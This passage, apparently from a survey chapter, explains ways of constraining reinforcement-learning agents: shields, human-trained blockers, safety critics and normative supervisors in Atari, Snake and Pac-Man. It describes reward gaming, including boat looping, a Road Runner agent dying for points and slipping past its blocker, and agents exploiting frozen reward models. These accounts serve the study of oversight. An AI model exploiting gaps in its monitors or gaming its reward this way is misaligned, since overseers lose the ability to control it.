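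The agent may also need to see the shield's memory. In the boat race, the agent cannot tell from the boat's position alone whether the loop is open, so the state should include whether the boat has hit a target since the last checkpoint. With this added, the game and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, and algorithms that reliably find the best policy in such processes will find the best one the shield allows.

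### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the game stays within the model, a shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one move available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking a move only if, in some game that fits the model, the move would leave a risk of violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

The proof holds however the agent chooses among the allowed moves, so it covers both the random moves of early training and the moves of an agent that has optimised against the shield for millions of games. A penalty gives no such guarantee, because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

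The shield's guarantee depends on its model of the game. If the real game does something that the model rules out, the algorithm counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every move from then on. This is mathematically reasonable, since nobody can plan for events outside the model, but it is a weakness when an agent exploits faults in the game. A designer who modelled Q\*bert from its rules would have left out the bug that made the platforms blink and the score climb. Training for a high score tends to lead agents to such bugs if they yield many points.

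Worst-case models can also be too strict. If another boat might swerve at any moment, the agent may have no move that rules out a collision, and then no shield exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a version for games with uncertainty, which blocks a move only if its risk is too high. In Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the risk of move a in state s is

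risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield allows moves whose risk is below a threshold and falls back on the least risky move if there are none.

This formula assumes that the agent will play as safely as possible from the next step on, which an agent that maximises its score has no reason to do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with four steps, where the agent can choose either a safe move or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster at each step. If the threshold is 10 per cent and the shield checks each step separately, it will allow the risky move every time. An agent that always takes it has about a 34 per cent chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴). A shield can avoid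 this by keeping track of the risks already taken. More recently, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) obtained a strict guarantee on the probability of avoiding unsafe states, during and after training, by adding information to the state. This method requires the designer to know the parts of the game's dynamics that matter for safety.

Other researchers have tried to build shields without a model supplied in advance. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) built the model from the agent's own experience and updated it during training. Their shield blocks moves that resemble ones that went wrong before, but permits untried moves so that the agent can explore. It significantly reduced the number of undesired events in their experiments, but such a shield cannot be guaranteed to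 prevent the first one. An inaccurate shield may also block moves that are safe and optimal, according to *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*.

Recent work has also addressed some practical obstacles. *Towards Responsible AI* extends shields to systems whose observations arrive late. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates decision trees that explain why a shield allows some moves and blocks others. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, and they could help a designer check whether they wrote the rule they intended.

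### Rules that a shield cannot enforce

"Eventually finish the race", or F finish, is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of play can break it. However long a boat has circled, it could still turn and finish, so there is no single move for a shield to block. The shield made finishing the highest-reward policy but did not require it, since a boat that sits at the start forever obeys the checkpoint rule.

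A deadline turns the goal into a safety property, because a missed deadline can be detected at a definite moment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. For a boat that must finish within 60 steps, the automaton needs a step counter. The shield would then allow two loops, since 16 + 40 = 56, and block a third, since 24 + 40 = 64. It would also stop the boat from waiting too long at the start, so the boat would have to finish regardless of what the score rewarded. But this works only if the model guarantees that the boat can finish in time. If another boat could block the course indefinitely, the environment would win the safety game from the beginning, and the designer would have to relax the deadline.

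Some newer shields handle "eventually" goals directly. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a class of specifications that can combine safety rules with goals the agent must keep achieving. One of its tests was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers and must surface before it runs out of oxygen. The specification says that the submarine should eventually go to the depth where a diver appears and that its oxygen must never reach zero. The initial model assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step underwater. If the game behaves differently, the shield corrects this assumption and weakens only the "eventually" goals it can no longer guarantee, while keeping the oxygen rule.

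A more basic limit is that a shield blocks only what its rules forbid. The CoastRunners agent could still have circled its lagoon under rules against crashing and catching fire. Each left turn near a target is an ordinary move for a racing boat and looks harmless by itself. Blocking the circling would take a rule written for it, and people usually write such a rule after they have seen the exploit. Baker and colleagues believed that their hide-and-seek agents had already reached the last stage of the game when the seekers began to surf on boxes, so it is hard to see how they could have written a rule against box surfing in advance.

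This makes shields better at closing a known loophole than at preventing specification gaming in general. Most work on shields isn't aimed at specification gaming. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) try to reduce violations of known safety rules while an agent explores, and they list reward hacking as a separate problem.

### The first experiments

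Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, Seaquest and the water tank. In the smaller grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shielded robot reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded robot trained with a large penalty for unsafe moves did not. In the driving simulation, a car earned reward for moving clockwise around a block. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

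In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored about as well as the unshielded agent. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield had the advantage of reading the internal state of the emulator, the program that runs the game.

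These results support the theory, but they only mildly test whether a shield can restrain an agent that gains reward by breaking the rule. Crashing reduced the car's reward, and running out of oxygen ends a life in Seaquest, so following the rule mostly helped the score in both cases.

### Looking a few steps ahead in Atari games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) used the Atari emulator itself instead of building a model of each game by hand, which would take a great deal of work. They first wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some were general, such as not losing a life, and others applied to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault, a shooting game. They detected violations from the life counter, the score and the colours of particular pixels. They found the pixel checks the most laborious and error-prone.

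They then tested seven trained agents, built with five leading algorithms of the time, from 30 starting positions in each game. An agent satisfied a property only if it never violated it in the 30 runs. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed. Twenty-four of the 43 properties, including the one about overheating, failed for every agent, and only four held for all of them. An agent must satisfy three of those four to score even a tenth as much as a person.

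Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50 per cent. Training had taught the agents little beyond the rules they needed to score.

Before each move, the shield in this study runs the emulator forward from the current state to search for a continuation of a fixed length that breaks no rule. It blocks moves that have no such continuation and picks the one the agent ranks highest from the rest. If every move leads to a violation within that length, the shield allows the agent's original choice. Because the emulator runs the game itself, the shield's predictions include any bugs, which a handmade model might miss. Someone still has to write a rule that forbids the result of a bug.

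With a lookahead of five steps and no further training, the shield prevented the violations that the researchers had classed as shallow, meaning those that a safe move within the previous ten frames could have avoided. It could not prevent many others. For the agent trained with DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for Atari games, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run with or without the shield. In Bowling, a ball misses all the pins because of a throw made hundreds of frames earlier, and the number of move sequences to check grows exponentially with the length of the lookahead. With 18 possible moves, five steps allow up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences. In practice the shield usually checks far fewer, because it starts with the agent's own choice and looks further only if that fails.

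The shield raised the average score only slightly. Giacobbe and Kroening suggest that this small gain explains why ordinary training does not prevent the violations, since the agents had little to gain from avoiding them. The agents also had little to gain from getting around the shield, and no chance to learn how, because the researchers added it after training. An agent that trained with a five-step shield and was rewarded for a forbidden outcome could learn to enter situations in which the violation was unavoidable but still six steps away.

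### Shields that use a learned model of the game

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield looked ahead without using the emulator. Their agent used DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns to predict how a game will unfold and trains its policy largely on these predictions. Before each move, the shield used the same learned model to generate 512 possible continuations. They set it to allow the agent's usual policy only if at least 99 per cent of these looked safe. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, took over. Additional networks estimated the danger beyond the end of each predicted sequence, which extended the lookahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.

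They compared agents with and without the shield in two games:

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations during training fell by 27 per cent in Assault and 69 per cent in Seaquest. The best score rose by 65 per cent in Assault and fell by 38 per cent in Seaquest, although Goodall and Belardinelli judge the Seaquest agents comparable over training as a whole. They trained each agent for a fifth of the usual number of frames and describe the results as preliminary. They also trained each agent only once, so the differences in score could easily be due to chance.

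Alshiekh and colleagues had reported no violations in Seaquest, whereas thousands remained with Goodall and Belardinelli's shield. Goodall and Belardinelli also counted every hit from an enemy as a violation, but their guarantee was weaker too. Their probability bounds assume that the learned model predicts the game perfectly, which it does not, especially early in training.

### Computing a shield during play

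In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) describe another way to shield agents in larger games. They used a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut the other snake off. The two snakes can be arranged in far too many ways to analyse in advance. But a snake can change direction only at crossings, so while it is in a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each choice at the next crossing. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case. They compare this with an earlier shield for a similar game, which looked ten steps ahead and took about six hours to compute beforehand.

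In the first experiment, a simple learning agent trained with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, and it never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent that had trained without a shield won 54.

Shields can also be too strict. In a later experiment, agents with a shield that blocked any move with more than a 1 per cent risk earned slightly less reward during training than agents with a looser one. The strict shield kept them away from apples near the other snake, which gave that snake time to eat its own apples.

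### The state of the tools in 2026

For several years, shields were hard to use outside the groups that developed them. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of software connecting shields to standard learning libraries, and to the skill needed to write a model in a specialised language. Their toolkit, published in 2026, has two parts. TempestPy computes a shield and attaches it to an existing training program in a few lines of code. MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid games, with slippery floors and hostile opponents, and generates the model of each game automatically. This removes one source of error, because the game and its model come from the same definition.

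They demonstrated the toolkit on two games, averaging each result over five training runs. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 per cent chance of sliding on each one. Shields with risk thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent both kept violations low and led to a high reward early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In the second game, an opponent patrols the grid and tries to catch the agent, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

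Shields are still hard to scale to large environments. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but notes that real applications may need far more. TempestPy lists every state of the model individually, so it suits only small games for now. In both TempestPy demonstrations, the agent lost a point for the forbidden outcome, so the demonstrations again tested rules that the reward already supported.

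### What happens when the shield comes off

If agents learned good habits from a shield, designers could remove it after training. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in Snake with agents that used deep neural networks. They trained one agent without a shield and one with an ordinary shield that blocked moves carrying more than a 1 per cent risk. They trained two more with "informed" shields, which also subtracted 100 points for each blocked move so that the agent would learn which moves were dangerous. One informed shield had a 1 per cent threshold and the other 50 per cent.

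Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. The table shows the number of wins for agents whose rewards encouraged them to attack the other snake:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1 per cent threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50 per cent threshold | 741 | 925 |

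When the agents played without a shield, the one trained without a shield did best by a wide margin. All four did about equally well when they played with one, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. So the benefit came from having the shield during play, and training with it left the agents less prepared to play without it. A second set of agents, rewarded mainly for eating apples, showed the same pattern.

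The agent with the ordinary shield never made the blocked moves or was penalized for them, so nothing in its experience distinguished them from safe ones. The informed shields' penalties helped, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties came too early, for moves that might lead to a collision some steps later, which made the link between cause and effect harder to learn. They also noticed that all three agents with shields concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of eating apples, a risky way to play that the shield had made safe.

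*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also describes agents as relying too much on a shield when it is suddenly removed. It proposes withdrawing the shield gradually, by applying it at each step with a probability that falls over time. The agent then makes some unsafe moves and learns to avoid them because they bring negative rewards.

Withdrawing the shield gradually works only if the game punishes the forbidden move. In Snake, a collision loses the game, so an agent without a shield still has good reason to avoid one. In specification gaming, the forbidden move raises the score. If the designer of the boat race withdrew the shield gradually, the boat would occasionally complete a second loop and earn 3 points. With enough practice it would learn to loop forever, which is still worth 35.8, compared with 15.1 for the best policy that obeys the rule.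 A shield against this kind of exploit therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent plays, unless the designer also changes the scoring.

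## Can a controller learn from people which moves to block?

A shield requires a formal rule and a model of the game. People can often recognise a bad move without either, but they can't watch an agent for the millions of steps it needs to learn. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a compromise on three Atari games. A person watched the agent for the first few hours and stopped its worst moves. A classifier trained on those decisions, called a blocker, then permanently replaced the person.

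### From human decisions to a blocker

At each step, the person sees the state of the game and the move the agent proposes. If the person considers the move catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances, they send a safe move to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. The system stores each state, the proposed move, and whether the person blocked it.

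Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They watched each game for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react in time. They then paused the game and trained the blocker, a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed move as input. Play resumed at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with the blocker deciding which moves to block.

The blocker scores each move between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Letting a catastrophe through is worse than stopping a harmless move, so the researchers started with a very low threshold and raised it only until the agent could learn the game. With a threshold of 0.1, for instance, the blocker would stop a move that scored 0.2, even though the person would probably have allowed it.

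The forbidden outcomes and the replacement moves differed between games:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Replacement for a blocked move | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Always "up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

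In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty for each blocked choice and kept choosing until the blocker accepted a move. The blocker always allowed the move with the lowest danger score, so the agent always had at least one move available.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The results in Pong and Space Invaders were therefore real successes, though on easy problems, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. With oversight, the Road Runner agent still died about 100 times per million frames, compared with 5,000 times without it.

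Blocking changes how the game responds to the agent's moves, which could make the game harder to learn. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign of this. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier test by some of the same researchers on a simplified version of Pong, reported no sign of it either. Later results are mixed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind, though the result assumes a perfect filter. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), frequent interventions made training unstable, apparently because the data switched abruptly between the agent's moves and the safety controller's.

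### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty for a catastrophic move but could still make it, except at the start, when a person blocked such moves as before. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could get in an episode, so the agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty.

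The penalties made catastrophes much rarer, but in all three games the rate seemed to settle above zero. To find out why, the researchers counted how often their blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe once it had mastered the game. They tried this with learning switched on and off, and with the agent either choosing moves at random according to its policy or always taking its top-rated move. The table gives attempts per episode:

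| How the agent chose | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. This points to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that plays well stops going near the bottom of the screen, so its recent experience contains no penalties for going there. Training on other situations can then change how it behaves near the bottom. In a regular Pong agent, the probability of a catastrophic move kept varying between about one in a billion and three in ten. When the probability is that high, the agent soon tries the move again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

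Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had described the same cycle in DQN agents. These learn from a store of recent experience, and large penalties stop working once the disasters drop out of it. Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. It trains on a separate store of dangerous states, so it keeps seeing them however rare they become. The agent then learns from

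reward + value of the next state − λF(next state),

where F is the fear model's estimate and λ sets the size of the penalty. With lost lives as the catastrophes, this raised the score in Seaquest and both raised the score and reduced deaths in Asteroids.

Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear model lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a dangerous state. They assume that ε is small, which is reasonable if disasters lower the score but not if they raise it.

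### How the Road Runner agent got past its blocker

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that has three lives and runs from a coyote. According to the rules in *OCAtari* (2023), the bird scores points by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote. On Level 1, the main way to die is to touch the coyote, and the bird can easily avoid this by running away.

Learning agents nevertheless tend to find a way to gain points by dying. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1. An agent that has not yet mastered Level 2 earns more points by repeating Level 1 than by moving on. A good human player would never get stuck this way, but an agent that improves its policy in small steps can, because its first attempts at Level 2 lower its score.

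An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this exploit, and deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because the bird looks different in that position. Agents had already found other gaps in a still earlier blocker.

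The agent did not need to know that a blocker existed, because random exploration sometimes took it to unusual places where the blocker failed to detect the danger. There the agent died without the usual penalty and collected the extra points, so training made the same moves more likely. The death rate had also spiked a few times earlier in training, but those spikes were brief and the reward fell during them. Training tends to correct a blocker's errors when they lower the agent's reward and to exploit them when they raise it.

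The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained it. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so human mistakes explain much of the failure. But the new blocker may still have had gaps that an agent could exploit, since the old one had also looked reliable for millions of frames.

The Pong blocker prevented every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues applied it to several new agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This "catastrophe loving" agent would have made many attempts, but it had learned its preference before the blocker was added, so it had not been trained to find attempts that the blocker missed. The forbidden zone in Pong is also a simple strip of the screen, which leaves less room for unusual cases than the encounters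 between the bird and the coyote in Road Runner.

### Optimisation as a search for errors

A blocker's accuracy in testing can be misleading, as the invented boat race shows. Suppose a person blocks every attempt to enter the loop, and a classifier is trained to do the same. The boat can enter from 100 slightly different positions, but the classifier recognises only 99 of them.

If the boat picks its position at random, the blocker stops 99 per cent of attempts. But after 500 random attempts, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that the boat has got through at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Looping still earns far more reward than finishing, so a boat that learns from its success will return to the unguarded position every time, and the same blocker will then stop none of its attempts. A penalty for blocked attempts may delay the discovery by making the boat try less often, but it doesn't reduce the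 reward for looping once the boat has found the unguarded position.

Saunders and colleagues tested their blocker on human decisions held out from its training data. Those decisions came from the same early period of play, so the test could show little about how the blocker would perform in situations the agent would seek out later. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes a similar problem for learned models of an environment. Such a model may predict well on average and still rank a bad policy above a good one, and an agent that optimises within the model may find that policy. The paper's standard for a safe model is similar to the one for an unhackable reward.

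Further evidence comes from agents that learn from a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour people prefer. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained reward models on comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most of their experiments, a program with access to the real score made the comparisons instead of a person. They then froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them.

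In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning from fresh comparisons. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their real score collapsed. With fresh comparisons, the score sometimes dropped temporarily, but the researchers saw no lasting exploitation, because the annotator could mark down a bad strategy once it became common.

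The same remedy should help blockers. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. This may be good enough in a video game, but it would not meet their original goal of training an agent without a single catastrophe. Unless people happen to be watching when the agent first tries a new exploit, they can label it only afterwards.

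### How much human time would it take?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of oversight with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. This comes to roughly four hours of the person's time.

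Human oversight took little time because the agent was a beginner that kept making the same mistake. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts to enter it fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that was this careful from the start would take 110 days. Overseeing better agents therefore takes more time, even though their rare mistakes matter just as much.

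A related problem arose in Space Invaders. After the overseer stopped the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, and the overseer rarely had a chance to label shots at the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

That shortcut works only if the designer knows where the dangers are and can start the game there. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their method, as it stood, would not scale to such games. They suggest calling on the person only in unfamiliar situations, or using agents that seek out catastrophes early on.

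More recent work moves the human effort into a simulator. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), people judge behaviour generated by a learned model of the environment, so the agent doesn't have to make its mistakes in the actual environment. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, consider continuous oversight too burdensome to be feasible in most cases. They have a person play a car-racing game for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, where crashes are harmless. The person then compares pairs of clips and can give a reason for preferring one, such as the other car driving onto the grass. This saves time, but the agent plans its moves to maximise a learned reward, so it could still exploit errors in that reward.

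### Later blockers and safety critics

Several researchers have tried to make learned blockers more reliable. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), an agent that combined a blocker with a learned model of the game had 7 catastrophes in one small grid game and 22 in another, compared with 54 and 157 for a standard agent with a blocker. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) trains several blockers and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It also checks several imagined steps ahead, which could help with dangers a player cannot avoid at the last moment.

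Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained a blocker on the agent's own accidents instead of human decisions, then tested it on new levels. In small grid worlds with one lava square, the blocker reduced the number of fatal moves. But when the agent had trained on more than 100 levels, it also solved fewer of the new levels with the blocker, possibly because the blocker stopped too many harmless moves. The agent did no learning on the new levels, so it could not discover what the blocker missed.

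*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* stores each catastrophic combination of state and move in a table and forbids it from then on. The agent can never repeat a recorded mistake, whereas a trained classifier may let the same one through again. But the table works only if exactly the same state can recur, and it doesn't block slightly different versions of the mistake. The paper suggests combining the table with a classifier. The combination would block some new mistakes while still blocking every recorded one.

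Much recent work uses safety critics, networks that estimate how much danger will follow from a state or move. Goodall and Belardinelli used two in their Atari shield and took the lower danger estimate, to avoid making the agent too cautious. Saunders and colleagues had earlier favored caution and set their threshold to catch every catastrophe, even if that meant many false alarms.

Like blockers, safety critics have trouble with unfamiliar behaviour. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that critics are often trained on a cautious policy's moves, which rarely include the moves that an agent pursuing a goal will propose. *FAITH* (2026) keeps old examples of unsafe behaviour in the training data while the agent's policy changes, which reduces forgetting. Its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so the theoretical guarantee does not apply to the filter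 in use. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports that its critic classified a non-negligible fraction of unsafe moves as safe.

A stricter approach is to search for a controller's weaknesses before relying on it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, did this for a game in which two simulated four-legged robots race to each other's touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter against an opponent whose only aim was to make the robot fail. They then trained the players with the filter on and kept it on during matches.

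Their robots won more often than those of eight rival methods and avoided violations in 90.0 per cent of games, or 87.9 per cent in a version with an attacker and a defender. Adding the same filter to other robots after training made them safer but barely changed how often they won, because they kept proposing moves that the filter had to correct. In Snake, by contrast, a shield added after training had worked about as well.

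Even with this preparation, about one game in ten included a violation, although every violation lost the game. The Road Runner agent had the opposite incentive, because dying raised its score. To prepare for such an agent, a blocker would have to train against the player itself, with the player rewarded for every forbidden outcome it got past the blocker.

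## Can written norms be enforced on a player during the game?

A learned blocker contains no rule that a person can read or edit, so changing what it blocks requires collecting more human decisions. Some researchers instead write the rules down as norms, meaning obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Before each move, a program called a normative supervisor works out which moves comply with them. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced this design in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) and tested it in Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts. Eating ghosts scores points, so the agent gives up points by obeying the norm, whereas in the first shield experiments following the rule mostly helped the agent.

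### Why a list of forbidden moves is not enough

Many norms have exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who may not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. Whether the turn is permitted can change from one moment to the next, and to work this out a program also needs to know that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

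Norms can also conflict. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a woman who has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but whose child then needs to go to hospital. She cannot do both, and most people would say that the child comes first. A program that treats both obligations as absolute has no acceptable answer.

Other norms, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after someone has broken a norm. For example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is still a violation, though a lesser one, so the second rule is not an exception to the first. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) argue in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that linear temporal logic, which designers usually use to write rules for shields, cannot properly express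 these obligations.

### Deriving a forbidden move

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligation and permission. It writes O(p) for "p is obligatory", so O(¬p) means that p is forbidden. "Defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is a good enough reason against it.
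- A defeater (⇝) blocks the conclusion of a defeasible rule without proving the opposite. Permissions that act as exceptions take this form.

The designer can also rank rules, so that one prevails when two conflict.

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at column 2, row 5. The supervisor has these rules:

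1. ⇒ O(¬eat). Pac-Man must not eat the ghost.
2. pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → in_north_range. If Pac-Man moves north, the ghost could enter the same cell.
3. scared, in_north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north). If moving north could mean eating a scared ghost, and eating it is forbidden, then so is moving north.

Rule 1 applies in every state, and rule 2 applies because of the two positions. Their conclusions and the fact that the ghost is scared satisfy the conditions of rule 3. The program then looks for rules that support the opposite conclusion and finds none, so moving north is forbidden.

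Adding the defeater "already_ate ⇝ eat" permits Pac-Man to eat ghosts once it has eaten one. After the first ghost, the defeater blocks rule 1, so one of rule 3's conditions no longer holds and Pac-Man may go north. If rule 1 were strict, the permission would have no effect.

### What the supervisor does at each move

The supervisor sits between the agent's view of the game and its policy:

1. It reads the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and which of the five moves (north, south, east, west and stop) are possible.
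2. It translates this information into facts and adds the norms, along with the "counts as" rules that apply in the current state.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which moves are obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the one with the highest expected score from the rest.
5. If no moves remain, the supervisor looks for the least bad one and saves a report of the position.

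The supervisor finds the least bad move by assuming in turn that each move is obligatory and running the prover again. A move's score is the number of rules that apply minus the number that this assumption defeats. The supervisor sends the highest-scoring moves to the policy, which chooses among them. In one recorded position, Pac-Man was caught between two scared ghosts. The researchers added the norm "if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still", and the supervisor then recommended only stopping.

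This score gives every rule the same weight, so two trivial norms could outweigh a serious one. The calculation is quick, at least in a small game. In the "vegan" tests described below, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to derive its conclusions, and the search for a least bad move took about 46 milliseconds.

Unlike a shield computed in advance, the supervisor does not need a model of how the whole game can unfold. The designer can also change the norms without retraining the agent. But someone still has to define each norm in terms of positions and moves, and the supervisor checks only the next move.

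### Vegan and vegetarian Pac-Man

The tests used a maze with 97 food pellets, two power pellets, and a blue and an orange ghost that moved at random. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost and 500 for winning. It lost a point per step and 500 points if a ghost caught it. The highest possible score was 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

The "vegan" norms forbade eating either ghost, and the "vegetarian" norms forbade eating only the blue one. A "hungry" agent had learned to eat scared ghosts for points, while a "safe" agent had learned to avoid all ghosts. In the larger set of tests, from 2022, Neufeld and colleagues trained each agent for 250 games and tested it for 1,000:

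| Agent | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Safe | None | 90.5% | 1,208.1 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | Vegan | 91.4% | 1,216.7 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

When the supervisor enforced the vegan norms, the hungry agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740. Its average score fell by about 400 points, mostly because it earned fewer points from ghosts, but it won almost as often as before.

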